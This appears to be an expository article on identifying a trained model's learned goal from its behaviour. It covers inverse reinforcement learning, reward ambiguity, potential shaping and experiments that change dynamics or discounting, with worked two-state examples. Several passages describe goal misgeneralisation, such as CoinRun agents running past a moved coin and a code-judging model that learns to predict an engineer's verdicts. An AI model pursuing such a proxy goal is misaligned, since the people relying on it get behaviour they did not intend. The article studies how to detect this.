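# Which environment changes can reveal the goal a trained model learned

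## What it means to identify a learned goal

Identifying a learned goal means using a trained AI model's behavior to work out which objective it is pursuing. Its behavior during training is seldom enough to tell. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. A network that had learned to get the coin would therefore make the same moves and earn the same reward as one that had learned to go right, so the researchers could not tell from training which goal a network had learned. They had to move the coin to find out, and the networks mostly ran past it.

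Moving the coin is an environment intervention, a deliberate change to the situation a model acts in. The two rules are candidate goals, meaning objectives that would each explain what the model has done so far. Working out which interventions would make candidate goals lead to different behavior is partly a mathematical problem.

### Rewards, policies and two kinds of agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes. A state is the agent's current situation, such as where the character and the coin are. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as jump. The dynamics give the probability that an action taken in one state leads to a particular next state. A reward function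 R assigns a number to each transition between states, and a policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

The agent tries to maximize the discounted sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. With γ = 0.9, a coin worth 10 now is worth 9 one step away and about 3.5 ten steps away, so an agent whose goal is the coin takes the short route. Q(s,a) is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on.

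A greedy agent always takes an action with the highest Q(s,a). A softmax agent takes every action sometimes, and better ones more often:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and λ sets how random the agent is. If two actions have values 2 and 1 and λ is 1, the agent takes the better one about 73% of the time. As λ shrinks towards zero it turns into the greedy agent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive this rule from an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices random. (For that agent Q includes the future bonuses too. Some authors apply the same formula to the ordinary Q, which gives a slightly different agent.)

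Rearranging the softmax formula gives Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)), so an observer who knows λ can calculate how much better one action is than another from how often the agent chooses each. A greedy agent always takes the better action, whether the gap is 1 or 1,000, so its choices don't reveal the gap's size. This is why many of the strongest positive theorems are about softmax agents, but a real network is not necessarily a softmax agent.

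Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) states the basic problem as finding a reward function that makes a given policy optimal in a known environment. IRL is usually applied to a human expert or an animal whose reward nobody has written down. The developers of a trained model know the reward they used in training, but they don't know whether the model's behaviour follows that reward or another one that happened to agree with it.

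### Ambiguity, distinguishing environments and goal misgeneralisation

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise definition of when two objectives agree in training. Developers train a model on a set of distributions, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible arrangements of the environment. The set is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies on every distribution in it. CoinRun with the coin always at the end fits this definition. So does the paper's example of a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. If the engineer never errs on the training snippets, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" have the same optimal policies on those snippets. The optimal policies differ on code with a bug too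 subtle for the engineer to notice.

The definition compares only optimal policies, so it fits the greedy agent best. Two rewards can have the same best action in every state but differ in how much better that action is than the alternatives. A softmax agent would then act differently under each reward, even in an unchanged environment.

A distinguishing environment is one in which two candidate goals call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define this for a true goal and a proxy goal. A proxy is a reward that favours much the same behaviour as the true goal in most of training, but very different behaviour in some new situations. Their running example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A maze layout is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for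 "go to the corner" falls short of the best possible return for "go to the cheese" by more than a chosen margin C, and non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the corner goal is also optimal for the cheese goal.

Because the definition says only "some", a layout can be distinguishing and still be a poor test. Suppose an open room has many equally short routes to the corner, and the cheese lies on one of them. Most of these routes miss the cheese, so the layout is distinguishing. But a mouse that cares only about the corner might happen to take the route through the cheese, and an observer would learn little from seeing it do so. A cleaner test puts the cheese where no best route to the corner passes, so that no single policy is optimal for both goals. The definition also checks only one direction, because it is meant for people who want training to penalise the proxy. An observer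 trying to tell two candidate goals apart has no reason to favour either, and so should check the layout in both directions.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new environment competently pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent doesn't act competently, as when the CoinRun character dies or gets stuck. Friedl and colleagues require a very high level of competence. Their misgeneralising agent is optimal for the training objective on all the training distributions, but on the new ones it is optimal for a different objective and does very badly on the training objective. They prove that a training method that does not favour one capable agent over another can produce such an agent whenever its training set is ambiguous between two objectives that diverge widely elsewhere.

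No real network is optimal everywhere, and Langosco and colleagues do not require it to be. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it came from an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it came from a "device", a fixed policy with no goal. If the reward earned is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation, they count it as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world where they could compute both probabilities, they gave a policy that walked to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and one that got stuck when its starting point moved a probability of 0.07. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and depends on how plausible one considers each possible goal beforehand.

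### What an experimenter can change

The simplest intervention separates features that always occurred together in training, for example by moving the coin away from the end of the level. The experimenter only has to guess which features those were.

A second kind of change alters the dynamics, meaning where actions lead. Amin and Singh describe a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, pays a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both accounts fit every step. Suppose the walls are then moved so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. If the agent heads for y, this shows that it values y and gives some information about how y compares with x. Outside toy mazes, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards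 via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of robotics labs, which can easily vary the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, and driving simulators with adjustable road conditions.

Changing the horizon or the discount factor changes how an agent trades off immediate and later rewards. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a prize, which one candidate goal values at 3 and another at 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, discounting over ten steps reduces the prize to about 35% of its value. It is then worth 1.05 under the first goal and 3.5 under the second, so the agent would wait under either goal. With γ = 0.8, the prize falls to about 11% of its value, or 0.32 and 1.07, so the agent would wait only under the second goal. The discount factor of a trained network can't be set directly, so in practice the experimenter changes the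 episode length or the delay before the prize.

An experimenter can also keep the task the same and change what the model is told. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a model answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, and is then told that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A model that aims to report the true weather will stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other readings, while one that aims to repeat the measurements will keep answering "no wind".

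New options force an agent to make a choice it never faced in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It had to head first for either the gem, which matched the original line's colour, or the red line, which matched its shape.

Lastly, the experimenter can change what follows from the agent's actions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base a definition of intention on such changes. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would want it just as much if the car were going to be wrecked anyway. So the money was his aim and the car a side effect, although the fire caused both.

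These kinds of change overlap. A new wall changes the dynamics and may also remove an option. Friedl and colleagues use causal models in which all of these changes are the same operation, replacing the rule that generates some variable in the environment. Sorting them by what the experimenter changes is still useful, because a candidate goal that explains the model's behavior under one kind of change may not explain it under another.

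### Two meanings of "the goal it learned"

So far "the goal" has meant whatever reward accounts for the behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn that into a measurement in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may ascribe goals to a system when this helps to predict it. For example, suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, with the cheese placed on the left or right at random. The best softmax prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

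The measure's inventors point out that a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. And if the cheese never left the corner in the data, "wants cheese" and "wants the corner" would get the same score, because they would predict the mouse's behavior equally well. The predictions have to cover changed environments before one goal can be identified as the best predictor.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that any score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. A good fit is most of what we need to forecast what a trained model will do in a new setting, so the argument is a stronger objection to claims about what the model's goal "really" is.

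In the stronger sense, a learned goal is something inside the network that drives its choices. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The clearest cases are systems that use a separate learned reward model to score imagined sequences of actions before acting.

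Language models have no such labelled part, but Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found something comparable on a small scale. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, they located 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose output encodes the next step of a programming task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they transplanted that output into a program in another language, the model usually wrote different code there that performed the same operation. When they cut those 122 heads off from the task description, the model could still largely carry out the step, and its performance dropped sharply only when they cut off a wider set of 250. The experiment shows that a model can hold an instruction in a form that causes action, but because the prompt spelled out the steps, it does not identify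 an objective that training instilled.

Ward and colleagues define intention in two ways, one based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities and the other on its behaviour alone. They prove the two definitions equivalent if the agent adapts optimally to every relevant change and adapts only to gain utility. Otherwise, the intention inferred from the agent's behaviour can differ from the one defined by its beliefs and utilities. From here on, "learned goal" means the reward function that best predicts the model's choices across environments, except where the text explicitly refers to an internal representation.

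### The two questions behind every test

An experiment can distinguish two candidate goals only if they differ in some environment that one can build. Some pairs never differ, but this is harmless. Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the starting point have changed. Other pairs do differ in some environment. For softmax agents, as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to determine the reward, as Villin and colleagues note, but an experimenter may not have access to the right two.

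Researchers who prove identification theorems usually assume that a model's behaviour will reveal its goal in an environment where the candidate goals call for different actions, because the agents in their theorems act optimally for their goal in every environment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list the conditions this assumption requires: the agent must observe everything, maximise a utility function and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. They think agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. A network with fixed weights may run past a coin because its goal was only to move right, or because it does not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

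## What behaviour in one environment leaves undecided

Watching an agent in only one environment leaves its goal partly undecided, even if the agent acts optimally for that goal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. There are often many, a problem they called degeneracy.

### The rewards that fit an optimal policy

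In this example, an environment has two states, A and B. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "go" takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. The agent always goes from A and always stays in B. We assume for now that its reward depends only on the state it arrives in, with r_A the reward for arriving in A and r_B the reward for arriving in B.

Ng and Russell's condition is that the agent cannot gain by departing from its policy for a single step. From A, the policy moves the agent to B permanently, earning r_B + 0.5r_B + 0.25r_B + … = 2r_B. Staying in A for one step first would earn r_A plus half of 2r_B, or r_A + r_B. Moving immediately is therefore optimal only if r_B is at least as large as r_A. The same check in B gives the same inequality, so half of all possible pairs of values for r_A and r_B fit what the observer saw.

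For any number of states, Amin and Singh write the condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward for arriving in each state. P_π gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy, and P_a gives them for action a. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R stands for R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, the discounted total reward that the agent collects from each state onwards by following its policy. The left-hand side is what the agent would lose, in each state, by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. The policy is optimal if the agent would never gain by doing this.

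Each combination of a state and an alternative action gives one linear inequality. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex region, so any weighted average of two such rewards also satisfies them. This region always includes a reward that is the same everywhere. Under that reward every action is equally good, so an agent might do anything, including what the observer saw.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward in the region under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. Amin and Singh tested a version of this rule that also prefers rewards with few non-zero entries. They simulated agents in 100 mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They also tried ten different weights on the preference for few entries. With behaviour from only one maze, even the best combination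 of maze and weight gave an error of more than 5 in the reward of at least one square. A tie-breaking rule gives the observer a single answer, but the rule, rather than the agent's behaviour, determines which reward in the region is chosen.

### Ambiguity that more experiments can remove

Amin and Singh separate two sources of this ambiguity. One is representational ambiguity, the harmless choice of a reward's scale (its units) and shift (its starting point). They remove it by rescaling every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when their rescaled versions match.

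Amin and Singh also classify the constant reward as representational ambiguity, because no experiment can rule it out. An agent with a constant reward might happen to imitate an agent with any other reward, so a method that always detected the constant reward would misidentify some other agent's reward. They therefore require a method to find the reward, up to scale and shift, only when the true reward is not constant.

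Experimental ambiguity is the ambiguity that remains after this, and a different environment may remove it. The two-state example has none as long as the reward depends only on the state, because every pair with r_B greater than r_A rescales to 0 for A and 1 for B. With a third state there usually is some, because rescaling fixes the values of the best and worst states but not the value of the middle one. The maze in which square y might or might not give a small reward is an example. Each new environment adds its own inequalities, and only the rewards that satisfy all of them remain possible.

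This division relies on the assumption that rewards depend only on states. If an agent can also value particular actions, more rewards fit its behaviour, and some describe goals that most people would call different.

### Potential shaping and a worked example

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and catalogue the changes to a reward that leave behaviour as it was. The best known is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

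R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the potential as a credit assigned to each state. Along any path, what the agent gains on entering a state cancels what it loses on leaving it, after discounting. Only the starting state's potential is left, so the return of every path from s falls by Φ(s). Every Q(s,a) falls by the same amount, so the differences in value between actions don't change. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential. With γ = 0.5, for example, a potential of −2 everywhere adds 1 to every reward.

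In the two-state environment, suppose Reward 1 is 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. Shaping it with a potential of 0 at A and 2 at B gives Reward 2. Under Reward 2, staying in A still gives 0, and going from A to B gives 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1. Staying in B gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0, and going from B to A gives 0 + 0 − 2 = −2.

An agent with Reward 1 earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 by staying in B forever. Going to B from A is worth half that, or 1, and waiting a step in A first halves the value again to 0.5. Leaving B and coming back is also worth 0.5, because the agent takes one step to leave and another to return.

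An agent with Reward 2 gets no reward for staying in B. From A, going gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, so it is worth 1, and waiting a step first is worth 0.5. Leaving B gives a reward of −2 and puts the agent in A, where its best plan is worth 1. That plan starts one step later, so its value is discounted to 0.5, and leaving B is worth −1.5 in total.

| State and action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Q under Reward 1 | Q under Reward 2 |
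|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, go | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, go | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Under both rewards, going beats staying in A by 0.5, and staying beats going in B by 1.5. A greedy agent therefore goes from A and stays in B under either reward, while a softmax agent with λ = 1 goes from A about 62% of the time and stays in B about 82% of the time. No amount of data from this environment can distinguish an agent with one reward from an agent with the other, even though their goals differ. One agent's goal is to be in B. The other gets no reward for being in B. It is rewarded for leaving A, and it stays in B because going back would lose more reward than leaving A again would gain.

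In this environment, choosing "go" in A always moves the agent from A to B, so Reward 2 has the same effect whether it rewards the choice or the move. An observer who assumed from the start that reward depends only on the agent's current state would reject Reward 2 because of that assumption, not because of anything the agent did.

### Other changes that leave behaviour the same

When an action can lead to more than one state, behaviour depends only on the average reward over those states. Suppose an agent pulls a lever that opens the left or the right door with equal probability. It might get 2 for the left door and nothing for the right, or the reverse. Pulling the lever is worth 1 on average in both cases, so the agent behaves the same way. Skalse and colleagues call a change in rewards that preserves this average S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. The term also covers any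 change to the reward for a transition that can't happen, such as staying in A and ending up in B. No such change is possible if rewards depend only on the state and action.

A much wider group of changes keeps the best actions best but alters how much better they are. Such a change can give each state any new value, as long as every action that was optimal yields exactly that value on average, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, and every other action yields less. Skalse and colleagues prove that these optimality-preserving transformations are the only changes to a reward that leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. For example, Reward 3 could give both A and B a value of 0 by assigning a reward of 0 for leaving A or staying in B, −1 for staying in A and −100 for leaving B. A greedy agent acts the same under Reward 3 as under Reward 1, but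 a softmax agent with λ = 1 leaves A about 73% of the time instead of 62%, and almost never leaves B.

All of this assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. An observer who sees only the agent's paths learns less. A softmax agent sometimes takes each action, so it eventually visits every state it can reach, and its paths hide only the rewards of transitions beyond its reach. A greedy agent's paths hide more. If it starts in B, it stays there and never shows what it would do in A. Staying in A might give a reward of 100 a step, and leaving B a reward of −99. Being in A would then be worth 200, or 100 after one step's discount, so leaving B would be worth 1 in total, while staying in B would still be worth 2. The observer would see the agent stay in B and have no sign that being in A was worth 100 times as much.

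| Change to the reward | Greedy agent | Softmax agent (λ known) |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Redistribution over next states | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number | Same behaviour | Usually different |
| Other changes that keep the best actions best | Same behaviour | Different |
| Changes at transitions the agent can't reach | Same paths | Same paths |

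Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistribution, alone or combined, are the only reward changes that leave the softmax agent's full policy the same. This holds whether or not the agent's objective also favours random choices.

The results for the greedy agent assume that when several actions are equally good, the agent sometimes takes each of them. An observer can then conclude that any action it never takes is worse. If a network always picks a single action, the observer can't conclude this, because the other actions may be just as good. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere then fits any policy.

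The results for the softmax agent assume that the observer knows the rule connecting values to action frequencies. Skalse and colleagues concede that people rarely follow such a rule exactly, and a trained network may not either. If a network leaves B 18% of the time, leaving may be worth 1.5 less than staying, or training may have stopped before the network settled on an action.

### One free number per state

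Cao and colleagues describe the whole set of rewards that fit a softmax agent with a single formula. In their setting the reward depends on the state and the action, and the observer knows the policy π, the dynamics, the discount factor and λ. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward makes π optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

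The sum is over the possible next states s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′ by taking action a in state s. The policy alone does not restrict v.

The theorem follows from counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add to 1, so the policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n × (k − 1) in all. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. One of these freedoms is harmless, because raising every v(s) equally only adds a constant to every reward, but the others can change what the agent appears to want.

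In the two-state example, the reward has four numbers, and behaviour puts only two constraints on them. The agent that Cao and colleagues study also values randomness. With λ = 1, the gaps between its actions are about 0.35 in A and 1.35 in B under both Reward 1 and Reward 2, so it goes from A about 59% of the time and stays in B about 79% of the time. The observer can put these frequencies into the formula. Choosing v(A) = 1.76 and v(B) = 2.46 then gives Reward 1, and lowering v(B) by 2 gives Reward 2.

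If both values are set to zero, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This is about −0.53 for leaving A, −0.88 for staying in A, −0.23 for staying in B and −1.58 for leaving B. An agent with this reward values both states equally, so it has no reason to plan ahead and picks actions for their immediate reward. The same behaviour therefore fits an agent that plans to reach B, one that is rewarded for leaving A and one with no long-term aim. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly assume this last, short-sighted kind of agent.

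The ambiguity grows with the size of the environment. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, 100 of the reward's 400 numbers stay free. If the reward can also depend on the next square, it has 40,000 numbers, and by Skalse's count 39,700 of them are free. But if each move has only one possible outcome, 39,600 of these are rewards for jumps that the grid doesn't allow. The remaining 100 are the potentials of the squares.

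### When the ambiguity is harmless

Behaviour is only one source of evidence about a reward. Skalse and colleagues compare sources by which rewards each can tell apart. One source is no more ambiguous than another if it tells apart every pair of rewards that the other does. An agent's Q-values are less ambiguous than its softmax policy, because the policy can be calculated from the Q-values but not the other way round. In the two-state example, the Q-values would distinguish the two rewards, since staying in B is worth 2 under Reward 1 and 0 under Reward 2. The softmax policy is in turn less ambiguous than the set of optimal policies, and the paths of a greedy agent are among the most ambiguous sources.

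Some sources cannot be ranked in this way, because each distinguishes some reward functions that the other cannot. The Q-value of pulling the lever would not show which door the agent is after, but the total reward from an episode in which the left door opened might. Q-values, however, reveal some kinds of reward shaping that total rewards do not. Combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. But someone who can only watch a trained model act has neither its Q-values nor its own tally of reward.

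The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that still fits gives the same answer to the observer's question. An observer who wants to predict what the agent will do in the same environment does not need to choose between Rewards 1 and 2, because both give the same predictions. Skalse proves the stronger result that, for softmax agents, all the rewards that fit the agent's policy rank every possible policy in the same order. Shaping lowers every policy's total from a given starting state by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy does better.

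A greedy agent's behaviour does not usually settle this ranking. Compare two agents that start in A, one that never leaves and one that goes to B but leaves B half the time. Under Reward 1, the first earns 0 and the second earns 0.4. Under Reward 3, they earn −2 and −40, so the ranking reverses. The greedy agent acts the same under both rewards, so an observer watching it could not tell which of these imperfect policies comes closer to its goal. Skalse proves that every environment, except one with a single state and two actions, has some rewards that share the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. This is because there are only finitely many combinations of best actions but infinitely many ways to rank the policies.

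The ambiguity matters when asking whether the agent wants to be in B or likes leaving A, because rewards of both kinds fit everything it does. It also matters to anyone who plans to move the agent to another environment, because the guarantees about predictions and rankings hold only for the dynamics and discount factor under which the observer watched it. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources of evidence from a single environment are ambiguous in similar ways, so adding another kind of evidence from the same environment may not help much. They see more promise in observing the agent in several environments.

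## When a change of dynamics or discounting identifies the reward

Whether several environments are enough to identify an agent's reward depends on how freely the experimenter can change them and on whether the agent's choices show how strongly it prefers an action or only which action it prefers. A greedy agent's choices show only which action it prefers, and the best result for such agents assumes that the experimenter can change the dynamics in any way.

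### An experimenter who can set any dynamics

Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can choose where each action leads from each state. The agent is greedy, and its reward depends only on the state it arrives in. Their algorithm finds this reward, up to scale and shift, in two stages. It needs only two actions. If the agent has more, the experimenter makes the others duplicates of these two.

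The first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs the states. Within each pair, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. If the agent stays in s rather than moving to s′, then R(s) is at least as large as R(s′), and if it moves, the reverse holds. All the pairs fit into one environment, so a single experiment eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. With 100 states, seven experiments leave only one. The experimenter can find the worst state with seven more experiments by keeping the state in each pair that the agent does not choose.

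The second stage prices every other state against these two. The experimenter turns the best and worst states into traps that the agent can't leave. In any other state s, action 2 keeps the agent in s, while action 1 is a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α. The agent can stay for good wherever it ends up, so the discount factor scales both options equally and doesn't affect the choice. The agent takes the gamble if

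αR_min + (1 − α)R_max > R(s)

and stays if the inequality goes the other way.

Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1 and s is worth 0.7. The agent stays in s when offered even odds of the best or worst state, so s is worth at least 0.5. It gambles when the chance of the best state is 75%, so s is worth at most 0.75. It stays again when the chance is 62.5%. After these three experiments, the value must lie between 0.625 and 0.75, and each further experiment halves the range. The experimenter can offer a different gamble in each state, so the same experiments measure the values of all the states at once. Seven halvings bring every range below 0.01, for a total of 21 experiments with 100 states. The number of experiments grows as log(d/ε) for d states and precision ε, so going from 100 states to 10,000 adds only 14.

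The algorithm works on greedy agents because each of its tests needs only a yes-or-no answer. It assumes that rewards depend only on states. The two-state environment is one of its pairwise tests, since "stay" keeps the agent in place and "go" takes it to the other state. Agents with Reward 1 and Reward 2 both choose B, so the algorithm would give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1 in either case. That fits the first agent, which is rewarded for being in B, but not the second, which gets no reward for being there.

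Amin and Singh concede that nobody can influence an agent's environment so freely, and they also consider an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments. A follow-up paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), studies a learner that acts on a person's behalf in one task after another. The person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the learner's choice surprises them.

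### Why two environments can be enough

A softmax agent's choice frequencies show how strongly it prefers one action to another, so each environment reveals more than which action it prefers. Cao and colleagues prove that observing such an agent in two environments is typically enough to identify the reward, even if the reward depends on both states and actions.

Suppose an observer watches two softmax agents with the same reward in different environments, or one agent that adapts when its environment changes. The formula that Cao and colleagues derived for a single environment holds in each:

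R(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′)

R(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

The observer knows the policies, the dynamics, the discount factors and λ, but not R or the values v₁ and v₂. Setting the two right-hand sides equal removes R and leaves one linear equation for each state-action pair. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknown values. Once the observer has v₁, they can compute R from the first formula.

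The equations can't determine v₁ completely. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every v₁(s) by c/(1 − γ₁) and every v₂(s) by c/(1 − γ₂), and changes no behaviour. The important question is whether the equations leave anything else open. Suppose two solutions differ by w₁ in the first environment and w₂ in the second. Subtracting one solution from the other gives, for every state and action,

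w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′)

Each side is a potential shaping of the reward, with −w as the potential. A solution is therefore a change to the reward that counts as shaping in both environments. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if only constant functions solve these equations. For such a pair, at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant. There may be no such reward, for example if the two agents optimize different rewards.

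Unlike Amin and Singh's algorithm, this method also recovers the reward's scale, because the observer knows λ. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the single-environment result to much more general states and actions, including continuous ones, so the ambiguity that the second environment has to remove also arises beyond small tables of states.

### The rank test

Cao and colleagues did not give a practical way to check whether a pair of environments is value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. For each action a, write the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. Then stack these blocks, one per action, into a single matrix with 2n columns.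 The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

rank = 2n − 1

The rank is the number of independent equations. It cannot reach 2n, which would determine every unknown, because the equations never determine the harmless constant. A rank of 2n − 1 means that only this constant remains undetermined. For three environments, the rank must be 3n − 1. The matrix contains only dynamics and discount factors, so an experimenter can run the test before observing any behaviour.

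In the two-state example, suppose the experimenter disables "go" in A, so that both actions leave the agent there, and changes nothing else. The discount factor is still 0.5. The table gives the coefficients of the four equations, with everything moved to one side. (This reverses the signs in the last two columns, which doesn't affect the rank.)

| State and action | w₁(A) | w₁(B) | w₂(A) | w₂(B) |
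|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A, go | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B, go | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The last row is twice the second minus the first, so it does not increase the rank. The third row is not a combination of the others, so the rank is 3, as required for two states. If the second environment were a copy of the first, the row for going from A would be twice the first row minus the second, and the rank would be only 2.

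This change works because both actions in A now have the same outcome, so the agent's choice there depends only on each action's immediate reward. An agent with Reward 1 gets nothing either way, so it presses "go" half the time. An agent with Reward 2 gets 1 for pressing "go", so with λ = 1 it presses "go" about 73% of the time.

This result also settles what the first environment left open. There, the agent studied by Cao and colleagues goes from A about 59% of the time under either reward, which means that going is worth 0.35 more than staying. That gap is the difference in immediate reward plus half the difference in value between B and A. If the observer learns from the second environment that the immediate difference is 0, B must be worth 0.70 more than A; if it is 1, B must be worth 1.30 less.

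Disabling "go" is a poor test of a greedy agent. With Reward 1, such an agent is indifferent between the two actions in A and might press "go" every time, just as it would with Reward 2. A better test swaps the two actions in A, so that "stay" leads to B and "go" leaves the agent in A. An agent with Reward 1 then presses "stay" to reach B, while one with Reward 2 keeps pressing "go" and collects 1 each time.

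Both tests assume that Reward 2 is given for pressing "go" rather than for the move from A to B. If it is given for the move, pressing a disabled "go" gives no reward and the agent is indifferent in A, as it would be with Reward 1. After a swap, it presses "stay" to make the move. Cao and colleagues cite the proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping that depends on the next state preserves the best policies under all dynamics. The two-environment theorem avoids this problem because its reward depends only on the current state and action.

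Rolland and colleagues tried the test on 100 simulated problems with 18 states, five actions and random dynamics. The rank was 35 every time, which is the 2 × 18 − 1 required. They also used a grid of 100 squares on which a move sometimes takes the agent to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one. To make the reward depend on actions, they penalized the agent by 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and nothing for up. Changing the probability of a random move from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to pass the test, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. So a small change to the dynamics can in principle be enough to identify the reward, if the observer knows the policies and the dynamics exactly.

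### Changing only the discount factor

If only the discount factor changes, the test is simpler. Rolland and colleagues take the transition matrix for one action, subtract the matrix for each of the others in turn, and stack the differences. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank n − 1, which means the agent's actions must differ enough in where they lead. In the two-state environment, the difference between "stay" and "go" has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). One row is the negative of the other, so the rank is 1, as required.

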